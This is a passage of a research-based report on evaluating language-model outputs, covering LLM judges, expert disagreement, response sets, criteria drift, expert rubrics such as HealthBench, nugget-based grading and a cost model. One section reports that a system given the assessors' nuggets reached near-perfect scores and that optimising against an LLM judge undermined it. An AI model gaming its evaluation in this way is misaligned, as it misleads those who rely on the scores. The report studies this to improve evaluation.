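Arnal and colleagues also used the expert answers to 32 of the questions as ordinary references, with the word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE. Individual scores had a weak positive correlation with the human scores, but the resulting rankings of models were of little use. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest BLEU score although the evaluators placed it third, and ROUGE gave the same score, 0.41, to three models whose human scores clearly differed. An LLM judge would compare meaning better than these measures do, but it would still have to distinguish which differences from the expert's answer matter.

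The paper's comparison probably exaggerates the experts' lead. Expert answers met the paper's standard for solving a question 92.4% of the time, against 56.9% for the best model, Fable 5, on the full set. But the same person wrote both the ideal answer and the list of requirements, so the answer would naturally cover the list. Question writers also rewrote their questions or lists, about 30 times on average, until an automatic check found that a model's answer met no more than 60% of the requirements. On the five general qualities, the experts led by only 4.33 to 4.14 out of 5. The blind rankings are better evidence that the experts were ahead, though they cover only 33 questions.

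### How often experts agree

Long research reports give experts even more to disagree about. ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores reports on computer science questions. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested the judge by having five experts rank reports from three systems at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set, and the researchers turned the rankings into 600 pairwise comparisons.

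The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of comparisons, and the judge agreed with them on 51.6%. Where the experts agreed with each other, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time, so expert disagreement can't account for all of the judge's errors. The similar overall rates therefore don't show that the judge was nearly as good as another expert.

The 55.0% agreement rate counts it as a complete disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving these cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. If they actually gave full credit, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons. Agreement by GDPval's formula would then be about 69%, close to the 70.8% in the GDPval study. Published agreement rates for open-ended work can't be compared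 without knowing how each study counted ties.

The judge was better at ranking systems than at comparing individual reports. Its rank correlation with the experts (Kendall's tau) was 0.40 for the six systems but 0.25 for individual reports. The judge rated reports from one of the systems, Elicit, higher than the experts did, and without Elicit the correlation for systems rose to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to one format and suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse to people than they normally would.

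Some of the disagreement arose because the judge scored each report separately for relevance, coverage and citations, while the experts had stated an overall preference. In a smaller experiment, experts gave both an overall preference and separate ratings. "Near-experts" judged reports on existing questions close to their field, and "deep experts" judged reports on questions they had written about their own research. The table shows how often the judge's score for each quality favoured the same report as the experts.

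| Judge's score | Near-experts' preference | Near-experts' rating of that quality | Deep experts' preference | Deep experts' rating of that quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paragraphs that are relevant | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claim | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims that citations fully support | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

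Agreement on coverage more than doubled when the experts rated coverage itself. Agreement on citations changed less at first, partly because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. When they checked the same claims, agreement rose to 75% on whether citations supported their claims and 69% on whether claims were fully supported. A developer who sees low agreement should therefore check that people and the judge rated the same thing before rewriting the judge's prompt.

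The experts also differed in what they valued. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's most closely followed their ratings of relevance and citations. Averaging such preferences may produce a ranking that none of the experts would choose.

On overall preference, the judge agreed with near-experts 65.0% of the time but with deep experts only 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues infer that LLM judges can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for a specialist. The evidence is thin, because the two groups assessed different questions, one system was replaced, and the groups produced only 60 and 75 comparisons. A stronger judge may not help much, since six alternatives, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of the original comparisons.

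### When a judge agrees with people more than they do with each other

In *EuroExec*, an LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual evaluators more closely than two evaluators of the same question agreed with each other. For their rankings of the responses, Kendall's tau was 0.47 between the judge and individual evaluators and 0.34 between two evaluators. For rankings derived from the lists of requirements, the figures were 0.51 and 0.43.

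A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being better than an expert. Suppose 80% of experts would prefer report A to report B. Two experts chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random expert 80% of the time. Its verdict matches the most common opinion and leaves out the view of the other 20%, who may have good reasons for preferring B.

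Another explanation, from Arnal and colleagues, is that the judge overstated the differences between models. Evaluators gave the best model 4.14 out of 5 and the worst 3.04, while the judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72. Stretching the scores can't by itself raise Kendall's tau, which depends only on order. But a judge that finds large gaps between models will put them in their usual order on more questions, and that order is a good guess at any evaluator's ranking. Such a judge could get a high tau and still miss the cases where a weaker model gave the better answer.

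Whether such a judge is good enough depends on what a developer needs it for. DeepSeek ranked all six models in the same order as the human evaluators, both on general quality and on the lists of requirements, so a developer could have used it to choose a model. But its scores were too inaccurate for reporting how many requirements the responses met, since it gave Mistral Large 27.2% where people gave it 37.8%.

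Human scores also depend on who gives them. Arnal and colleagues calculated results separately for the ten strictest and the ten most lenient evaluators. Each model's share of solved questions changed, but the ranking stayed nearly the same, except that the strict group's scores hardly separated the top two models. In resampling tests, 100 questions were typically enough to distinguish each model from the one ranked just below it. Evaluators can therefore disagree about single answers and still produce a reliable ranking, if there are enough questions and the models differ by as much as these did.

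### Forced choices and response sets

In most meta-evaluations, a rater must choose one verdict even if two seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a response set, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable.

Suppose Dana and Eli both think the summary about hormone levels could fairly get either "yes" or "no" for relevance, but each has to choose one. Dana gives it the benefit of the doubt and chooses "yes". Eli is stricter and chooses "no". Their recorded answers differ, although their opinions are identical. They would also have recorded these answers if Dana thought only "yes" was defensible and Eli thought only "no" was.

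| | Response sets | Forced choices | Raters who accept "yes" | Raters who accept "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept either rating | {yes, no} and {yes, no} | yes, no | 100% | 100% |
| They really disagree | {yes} and {no} | yes, no | 50% | 50% |

The general relation between the two kinds of rating is:

P(k) = Σ P(k | S) × P(S)

Here P(k) is the share of raters who choose rating k when they may give only one, P(S) is the share who have the response set S, and P(k | S) is the chance that someone with that set chooses k. The sum runs over all possible sets. Guerdan and colleagues call the table of P(k | S) values the forced-choice translation matrix. If a team knows only the forced choices, many combinations of response sets and matrices fit them equally well, as with Dana and Eli.

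Forcing raters to choose one rating when either would be fair can make a team choose the wrong judge. Imagine 100 summaries, of which 60 are clearly accurate, 20 are clearly inaccurate and 20 could fairly get either rating. Human raters who have to choose rate the borderline summaries accurate. Judge A identifies the same summaries as borderline but rates them inaccurate. Judge B rates them accurate, but does the same for 10 of the clearly inaccurate summaries. Judge A agrees with the human ratings on 80 summaries and Judge B on 90, so the team picks Judge B, even though Judge A differs from the raters only on borderline summaries.

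Now suppose the team wants to hold back any summary that a reasonable reader could call inaccurate, which means holding back 40 of the 100. Judge A flags exactly those 40. Judge B flags 10 of them and lets the other 30 through, so it decides correctly on only 70 of the 100. Judge B won the comparison because it resolved doubtful cases the way people did, which hid its failure on clear ones.

Response sets would have shown the difference. For each summary, the team would record the share of people who accept "accurate" and the share who accept "inaccurate", do the same for the judge, and add up the squared differences. Judge A's average across the summaries would be 0. Judge B would score 1 on each of the 20 borderline summaries, where it accepts only one of the two ratings, and 2 on each of the 10 bad ones it passed, for an average of 0.4. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this measure, a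 form of mean squared error, for tasks where raters may have several reasonable choices.

They tested it with nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. They chose judges by various agreement measures, then checked how well the chosen judges could decide which outputs to filter out and estimate how common a property was. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

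In one case, a forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate the fluency of summaries, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. The usual measures did sometimes pick the best judge for the practical job, as Cohen's kappa did on one task about whether a sentence follows from another.

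The 31% comes from simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied the probability that someone who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They could estimate this probability for the judges by asking them for both forced choices and response sets, and for fluency it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. They assumed that people fall somewhere in the range they found among judges. The experiment therefore shows how badly the usual method can fail under plausible conditions, but not how often it fails in practice.

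Hwang and colleagues found some direct evidence that experts accept more than one rating for the same case. When the judge and an expert had disagreed about relevance, they showed the expert the judge's reasoning. The expert could keep the original rating, switch to the judge's, or accept the judge's as a subjective but viable choice. Experts kept their original rating only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Some experts may have deferred to a plausible explanation, as the crowd workers in an earlier section did with suggested labels, so the true share of cases with two defensible ratings is probably lower than these figures suggest.

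A team can often remove the indeterminacy by changing the question. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to show what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". The team can fix ambiguity by adding context and reduce vagueness by defining the concept. For Dana and Eli, a rule that the first sentence must answer the query would remove the indeterminacy, if that is what users want.

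Where no such rule makes sense, Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" or "tie" option, with clear instructions on when to use it. The uneven use of ties in *PRIMEAPE* suggests that these instructions matter. If a clear "maybe" doesn't fit the task either, raters can tick every rating they consider reasonable. This takes more thought per answer, but a team that already has forced choices doesn't have to start again. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with full response sets.

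A team that has only forced-choice ratings should at least keep each rater's vote. It can then run the judge several times on each answer and compare the distribution of the judge's verdicts with the distribution of human votes. A measure of this kind, a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, did best among the forced-choice measures. It did nearly as well as response sets as long as fewer than about 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one.

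### Criteria that change during grading

Response sets describe what a person considers reasonable at one moment. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that this can change while the person is still grading. They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks and keeps those that best match the user's grades. The practitioners were asked to check a model's output on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to list up to three well-known people or things and describe each in a sentence.

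The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they couldn't find out what their criteria were until they had started grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe two forms. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

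One practitioner noticed that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others "Nike", and began to wonder whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable at all. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the practitioner said. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those grades would make the rater look reliable even though they differed from the rater's actual judgment.

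Drift in a rater's standards limits how well any judge can appear to perform. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs each contain one item that is not a proper noun, with 10 of these outputs in each half of the set. A rater fails the 10 in the first half, then relaxes the rule and passes the 10 in the second half. A judge that applies the relaxed rule perfectly will agree with only 90% of the ratings. If the team then revises the judge to match the early ratings, it will be teaching the judge a rule that the rater has abandoned.

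Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging some outputs. Their study was small, and the practitioners spent at most 40 minutes grading an unfamiliar task, so their criteria may have drifted partly because they were still learning the task. Someone who has checked drug doses for years will probably revise their criteria less. But the two practitioners who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful, and one of the others said everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

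A team can follow that advice by grading a batch of answers, writing down the criteria, and then regrading the batch. It should rate the answers set aside for the final test only after that, because ratings made under an abandoned rule would make that test unreliable too. A new version of the product may produce new kinds of answer, and the criteria may change again. The team then has to recheck old ratings, even for unchanged answers, and the estimate of less than a day for meta-evaluation doesn't include that time.

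## Expert rubrics and lists of required facts

An abstract can have many good summaries, but an expert can still list what a good summary must contain and avoid. Such a list of criteria for one question is called a rubric. An LLM judge checks each answer against the rubric, and a program adds up the points. As with a reference answer, the expert does the work once per question, but the model being evaluated can answer in its own way.

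Some rubrics use the same criteria for every question. Farzi, for example, has a judge grade every search result on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit. Question-specific rubrics contain more of the expert's knowledge because they can name the facts a particular answer needs.

### Scoring a summary

Suppose a user asks whether ashwagandha helps with tiredness, and the software summarises the abstract of the trial. An expert who has read the abstract might write these criteria:

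| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States whether tiredness differed between the extract and the placebo | +5 |
| Says that the participants were overweight men aged 40 to 70 | +3 |
| Says that each treatment lasted eight weeks | +2 |
| Makes a claim that the abstract does not support | −6 |

The judge gets the query, the abstract, the summary and one criterion at a time, and replies "met" or "not met". For the last criterion, "met" means that the summary has the fault. The score is:

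score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points

A summary that covers tiredness and the participants but omits the duration scores 8/10, or 80%. One that includes all three facts but adds that the extract prevents heart disease scores (10 − 6)/10, or 40%. If the judge misses the false claim, that summary scores 100%, so a single wrong verdict can change a score by 60 percentage points.

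The expert also has to choose the weights carefully. A summary that describes the participants and the duration but never mentions tiredness scores 50%, the same as one that only answers the user's question. Most users would much prefer the second, so the expert can give more points for answering the question or make that criterion compulsory.

The earlier summary about hormone levels meets the first criterion as written, even though it mentions tiredness only at the end. An expert who wants that summary to fail has to word the criterion to exclude it.

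### What a rubric keeps of a gold standard

Like a reference answer, a rubric supplies human content for each question, and a team can reuse it for every later version of the product. The wording of its criteria determines how much of the answer it supplies. If a criterion is "gives the dose as 21 mg a day", the judge only has to compare the response with it, and a rubric made up of such criteria is close to a reference answer split into parts. If the criterion is just "gives the dose", the judge needs the paper to find out whether the dose is right.

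A rubric's specific criteria don't cover every possible error. A summary might wrongly say that the men received the extract by injection, and only the catch-all criterion about unsupported claims would cover that. To apply that criterion, the judge has to check every statement against the abstract, which is the harder task that references were meant to avoid. Rubric scores are also harder to interpret because they depend on how the experts divided the points, whereas an average of 80% on a gold standard means that about 80% of the answers matched.

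### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to medical conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that other developers can run, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create the test's 5,000 conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, just under ten per conversation.

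Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. They quote one criterion that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30% of the criteria for their questions described something to avoid.

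OpenAI's grader is GPT-4.1. To test it, physicians judged whether model responses met 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations and describe important behaviours that physicians strongly agreed on. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, reports that the test included 29,511 judgements, each made by two to five physicians.

The measure is macro F1. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, it is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", with equal weight however common each verdict is. Let TP and TN be the numbers of criteria that the grader correctly calls met and not met, FP the number it wrongly calls met, and FN the number it wrongly calls not met:

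macro F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

On a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, compared with 0.681 between physicians. This confirmed OpenAI's finding that the grader agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with each other. As with the judge in *EuroExec*, this higher agreement doesn't make GPT-4.1 better than an expert.

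A macro F1 of 0.707 is not high either. The hypothetical judge that passed 178 of 180 good answers but caught only 6 of 20 bad ones would score 0.69. GPT-4.1's errors may be distributed differently, but a grader with this score could still miss many unmet criteria.

A bigger limitation is that the test covers only the consensus criteria, while most of HealthBench's criteria belong to a single conversation. *MeditronFO* shows why this matters. Its grader, Gemma 4 31B, did about as well as GPT-4.1 on the physicians' test, with a macro F1 of 0.698 against 0.672 for the physicians, yet it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria. The paper also compares OpenAI's published scores for the model gpt-oss-120b with scores from another grader:

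| Part of HealthBench | GPT-4.1 as grader | Qwen3 30B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| The 1,000 hard conversations | 22.8% | 50.2% |
| Consensus criteria only | 90.6% | 90.1% |

The graders nearly agree on the criteria that physicians checked but differ by 16 points on the full set. Rerunning the model could explain some of that difference, but it is unlikely to move one score by 27 points and leave another unchanged. The physicians' test can't show which grader is right on the criteria they didn't check. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under the same grader, which is sensible for anyone who uses HealthBench.

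### Expert rubrics in 2026

*ClinConsensus* uses expert rubrics to evaluate Chinese medical models and checks its grader criterion by criterion with HealthBench's measure. Its list of common failures includes answers that omit the signs of an emergency and answers that do not fit Chinese guidelines, regulations or access to care. A rubric translated from English would probably miss many of these mismatches with Chinese healthcare, because it would have been written for another health system.

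*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for turning an expert's requirements into a reusable test. The expert gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 100, and sets a pass mark for the whole task. The expert also chooses whether code or a jury of language models checks each criterion. The jury passes a criterion only if more than half of its members do.

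One study tested whether a jury of five small models could replace a jury of five large ones, using 75 tasks, mostly in science and mathematics. The two juries gave the same verdict on 76% to 90% of individual criteria, depending on which system had written the answers. The small models split three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large ones. Many differences between the juries' verdicts cancelled out when the points were added up, and most tasks got the same score from both. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score was 49.6% with the large jury and 37.3% with the small one.

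The small jury cost $0.0019 per criterion and the large one $0.064, so grading one model on all of HealthBench's criteria would cost about $90 with the small jury and $3,100 with the large one. Looram and colleagues collected no human verdicts, so their study shows how far the juries differ but not which is more accurate. A team could use the small jury for daily checks, but the team would need human ratings before trusting either jury on an individual criterion.

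### Lists of required facts

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, use a similar method and call each required fact a nugget. According to *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), the method dates from the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. The method was expensive in its early years because paid assessors had to look for every nugget in every answer, but language models can now do this matching.

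In a 2024 TREC task, systems had to write reports from ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each of 19 report requests, assessors read relevant documents in the original language and wrote 10 to 20 questions with accepted answers (nuggets), without help from a language model. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one question was what the lawsuits alleged.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, used these nuggets with an automatic grader based on Llama 3.3 70B. The grader goes through a report sentence by sentence, looking for a correct answer to each question, and separately checks whether the cited documents support the sentence. Two of its measures are:

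nugget recall = nuggets covered / all nuggets

nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences in the report

A report that covers 12 of 15 nuggets in 30 sentences has a recall of 80% and a density of 0.4 nuggets per sentence. One that covers 9 of them in 12 sentences has a recall of 60% but a density of 0.75, and a busy reader may prefer the shorter report.

Nuggets lose their value as a test if a system has them in advance. Dietz and colleagues built a system that drafts its own nuggets and writes a report to cover them. When they gave it the assessors' nuggets or other details of the grading, it could reach nearly perfect scores. Without that information, it still guessed some nuggets, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer, the maker of Roundup, to pay one plaintiff. Guessing what an expert would want to know is partly good research, so a high score earned this way may be valid, but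 it is weak evidence of qualities that the nuggets leave out.

Judges without nuggets have a similar weakness. Dietz and colleagues describe an earlier test of UMBRELA, an LLM judge that grades how relevant search results are. Its ranking of systems had correlated with the human ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.89. When systems used UMBRELA's grades to reorder their results, tau fell to 0.63 overall and to 0.38 among the top ten systems. Human assessors found that the reordering did improve the results, but UMBRELA no longer ranked the best systems reliably.

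### Rubber-stamping

A team can save time by having a model draft the criteria and asking an expert to approve them. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, warns against this in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) because people who see a machine's proposal before forming their own opinion tend to approve it without proper scrutiny, especially under time pressure. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* adds that a team that then uses the approved verdicts to improve the judge builds their mistakes into it.

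Blind human ratings, as in meta-evaluation, avoid this, but Dietz considers them wasteful. Experts have to reduce a long, complex answer to a single number, which is tiring, and they overlook details and change their criteria along the way.

Dietz proposes that experts decide which information matters and language models only look for it. In a prototype tool, the expert reads answers from several systems in random order, without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or types notes. One note on a report about avocado farming in Mexico is "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity." The model rewrites it as a question, which the expert can edit, and shows which answers would match. If too many or too few match, the expert changes the wording. The expert also marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or avoid, and the model may not propose nuggets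 of its own.

Dietz's warning is better supported than the proposed remedy. The crowd workers who readily adopted suggested labels behaved as Dietz predicts, although they were labelling text, not approving criteria. Approving criteria may be riskier still, because an expert can reject a bad criterion on the list but has to notice a missing one unprompted. Dietz describes how the tool meant to remedy this works but reports no experiment on whether it produces better nuggets.

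Experts who use the tool to look for nuggets in the systems' answers may overlook a fact that every system left out. The tool also lets them adjust the weights at the end, after checking whether the ranking of systems fits their own impression. This may expose a faulty nugget, but an expert who keeps adjusting until the ranking looks right has only confirmed that impression.

The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* calls language models "very reliable" at matching nuggets to answers. That is too optimistic for rubrics in general, since agreement on HealthBench was modest and the juries in *AsymmetryZero* disagreed with each other. Matching a name or an amount is probably much easier than deciding whether a reply explains a risk clearly.

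### Rubrics written by models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) measured how much accuracy judges lose when a model writes the rubric instead of a person. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference. For each pair, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Judges then chose the better response with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with the human one. The table shows how often they made the same choice as people.

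| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

GPT-4o mini with a human rubric did better than Gemini 3 Pro with a rubric it generated itself. Similarly, in *No Free Labels*, small judges with human references did better than GPT-4o without references. Extra computing did not help Gemini 3 Flash, which stayed at about 57% however many criteria it sampled. It reached 75% with two human criteria and 85% with eight.

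The gap would be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which judge models had made reasoning errors. This selection is why some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. But the last two columns cover the same judges and pairs, so the difference between those columns comes from the rubrics.

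Human preferences can partly replace human rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 36,591 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. A model proposed criteria to distinguish the two responses, and the method kept the criteria that best predicted the human choices, concentrating on close cases. For each new question, it picks six of these criteria. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, accuracy on *RubricBench* was 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the human rubrics.

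This is a strong result, but the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets that *RubricBench* draws on. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the remaining pairs may still reflect the same annotators' tastes. On safety questions, the learned criteria reached only 83.8%, against 92.5% for human ones. The method also still relies on human work, replacing experts' criteria with tens of thousands of human choices, which exist for general chat but not for most specialist products.

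A team with some expert rubrics can give them to a model as examples for writing new ones. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that a fairly small model wrote poor rubrics from instructions alone, but better ones when it first saw expert rubrics for similar questions. A few hundred expert rubrics could therefore help a model write rubrics for a product with thousands of questions. If experts only approve the model's rubrics, though, Dietz's objection applies.

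### Where rubrics fail

A missing criterion can reverse a verdict. In one *RubricBench* case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks only the calculation, so a response that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails. People who write rubrics can make the same kind of mistake, but they are more likely to notice that a question is faulty.

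Vague criteria fail in a different way, because nearly every answer meets them. Dhole compared HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria with broad ones such as accuracy and completeness. Judges often decided that good and bad responses both met the broad criteria, which produced ties. They picked the good response more often when they used the specific criteria. The test somewhat favored the specific criteria, because a model had written the bad responses to fit the rubrics of unrelated questions.

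An expert who has one solution in mind may write criteria that a different good answer can't meet. A task in *AsymmetryZero* asks for a general description of a mathematical object, the third cohomology group of a Lie algebra. One criterion requires a proof that a particular element, which the task never mentions, has a certain property. GPT-5.4 explained that no more specific result was possible without further information, and all five large judges failed its answer on this criterion. One objected that it had used a different Greek letter. The judges were applying the criterion as written, so their agreement isn't evidence that the criterion was fair. A team is more likely to find such criteria by reading good answers that scored badly than by checking whether judges agree.

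Judges also misapply sound criteria. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a screenplay about a real professional quarterback. The judge noted that neither response used a real quarterback, then chose the one that met the other four criteria, as if this requirement were worth only one point out of five. Enforcing compulsory criteria in the scoring program as well as in the prompt would prevent this.

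Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often fail to change their verdict when a criterion is reversed. The researchers could also partly predict verdicts from the rubric's text alone. This second finding is less worrying, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A team can run the reversal test on its own judge. For example, the judge shouldn't decide that a summary meets both "states whether tiredness differed" and "does not state whether tiredness differed".

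Rubrics tend to favour long answers. Each extra fact is another chance to earn points, and an answer loses points only for faults that the expert listed. In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness. The Google summaries that Agnoli and colleagues tested averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but 21.6% for completeness. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13% overall, according to Inspect Evals. Their low score probably reflects short replies at least as much as bad advice, though the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

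*InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a related set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length. A team with its own rubric can set a word limit or report points per sentence alongside the total, as the TREC graders do with nugget density. In the ashwagandha example, a limit of three sentences would force the software to choose which facts to include, which users want it to do well.

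## The trade-off among trust, scale and flexibility

Elicit's term "scale" covers both the effort needed to set up an evaluation and the effort needed to repeat it. This makes the three-way trade-off hard to test, because a method can be slow to set up but then take almost no effort to repeat.

The table therefore treats the first run, a repeat run after the product changes, and a move to new questions separately. "Fixed benchmark" means a public question set, such as SQuAD, that ordinary code can grade. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

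| Evaluator | Trust | Scale: first run | Scale: repeat run | Flexibility: new questions and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | High, because a specialist reads every answer, though specialists may disagree | Slow, because each answer takes minutes or hours | Just as slow, because old ratings don't cover new answers | High, because experts can assess almost any kind of answer, though a new subject may need a new expert |
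| Fixed benchmark | High for its own questions if the answers are right, low for a product that does something else | Fast, because the questions and answers already exist | Almost free, because code does the grading | Low, because somebody has to build a new set, and code can check only simple answers |
| Reference-based judge | High where there is one right answer, because the judge only has to compare two texts | Slow, because people write and verify every reference | Cheap, because the same references work for every version | Low, because each new question needs a reference, and many open-ended tasks don't suit one |
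| Reference-free judge with meta-evaluation | Medium, because the judge has to assess the answer itself and people check only a sample | Fast, because the ratings take about a day | Cheap, until the judge or the answers change enough to need new ratings | High, because nobody has to write anything for a new question, though a new kind of task needs a new check |
| Rubric judge | High for criteria that name checkable facts, lower for criteria that need judgement | Slow, because an expert writes criteria for each question | Cheap, because the same criteria work for every answer | Medium, because rubrics suit open-ended tasks but each new question needs its own |

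No method is best on trust, scale and flexibility all at once, but trust and scale don't always conflict. A reference-based judge is trustworthy and easy to run repeatedly, though it lacks flexibility.

The trustworthiness of rubric judges varies especially widely. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses criteria such as a computed value within a stated tolerance. Its judge differed from the majority of human raters on 3.8% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and people used rubrics to score answers made to differ in quality, and their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.20. The correlation rose to 0.38 when both compared answers directly. Kappa and rank correlation measure different things, but 0.20 is low for either.

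Even with a stronger judge, evaluators need human ratings to check whether its scores match people's. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, using a 100-point scale. On average, Opus 5.5 scored the projects 41 points lower than the assistants did and GPT-6 Sol 48 points lower, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored them only 6 points lower. Yet Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, and Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 0.46. Opus 5.5 would have been a good choice for ranking the projects but a terrible one for deciding who passed. The models had no report of how the students' code ran, which may explain some of the gap, and the assistants may have been generous.

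### A first-year cost model

Suppose a team has 300 questions and wants to know whether a reference-based or a reference-free judge will take more human time in its first year. All the numbers here are assumptions. Writing a reference takes 40 minutes, so 300 take 200 hours, and repairing a tenth of them takes another 20. Each check of a judge uses 200 human ratings. With a reference to compare, a rating takes one minute, so a check takes 3 hours 20 minutes. Without one, the rater has to consult the source, which takes three minutes, so a check takes 10 hours. For n checks, the totals in hours are:

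with references: 220 + 3.33n

without references: 10n

Both methods take 330 hours at 33 checks a year, or one every 11 days. Checking the judge monthly would take 260 hours with references and 120 without, while checking weekly would take 393 hours with references and 520 without.

Different assumptions move this point a long way:

| Change to the assumptions | Checks at which the costs meet |
|---|---|
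| None | 33 |
| The team replaces 100 of the questions during the year | 44 |
| The team replaces all 300 questions once | 66 |
| A reference takes an hour to write | 50 |
| A rating without a reference takes five minutes | 17 |
| It is the second year, with the same questions and another 20 hours of repair | 3 |

Each new question takes the first team 44 minutes, including repair, but adds no work for the second team unless it is different enough to need another check. If all 300 questions changed every month, the second team would have to run nearly 400 checks a year to spend as much time as the first. If the questions stay the same, references quickly become the faster method, because from the second year the first team only has to make repairs.

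Two hundred ratings is a realistic size for a check. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a paper on searching chat histories, had two people grade 125 items each. But three minutes per rating may be too low for longer answers. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), research assistants took about four hours to grade 48 biology answers, or five minutes each. The students in the study by Feng and colleagues took 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from models of different ability and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model. For the professional work in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report over an hour per comparison, so 200 ratings would take at least five working weeks. References for such work also take much longer to write, so the model applies best to short answers.

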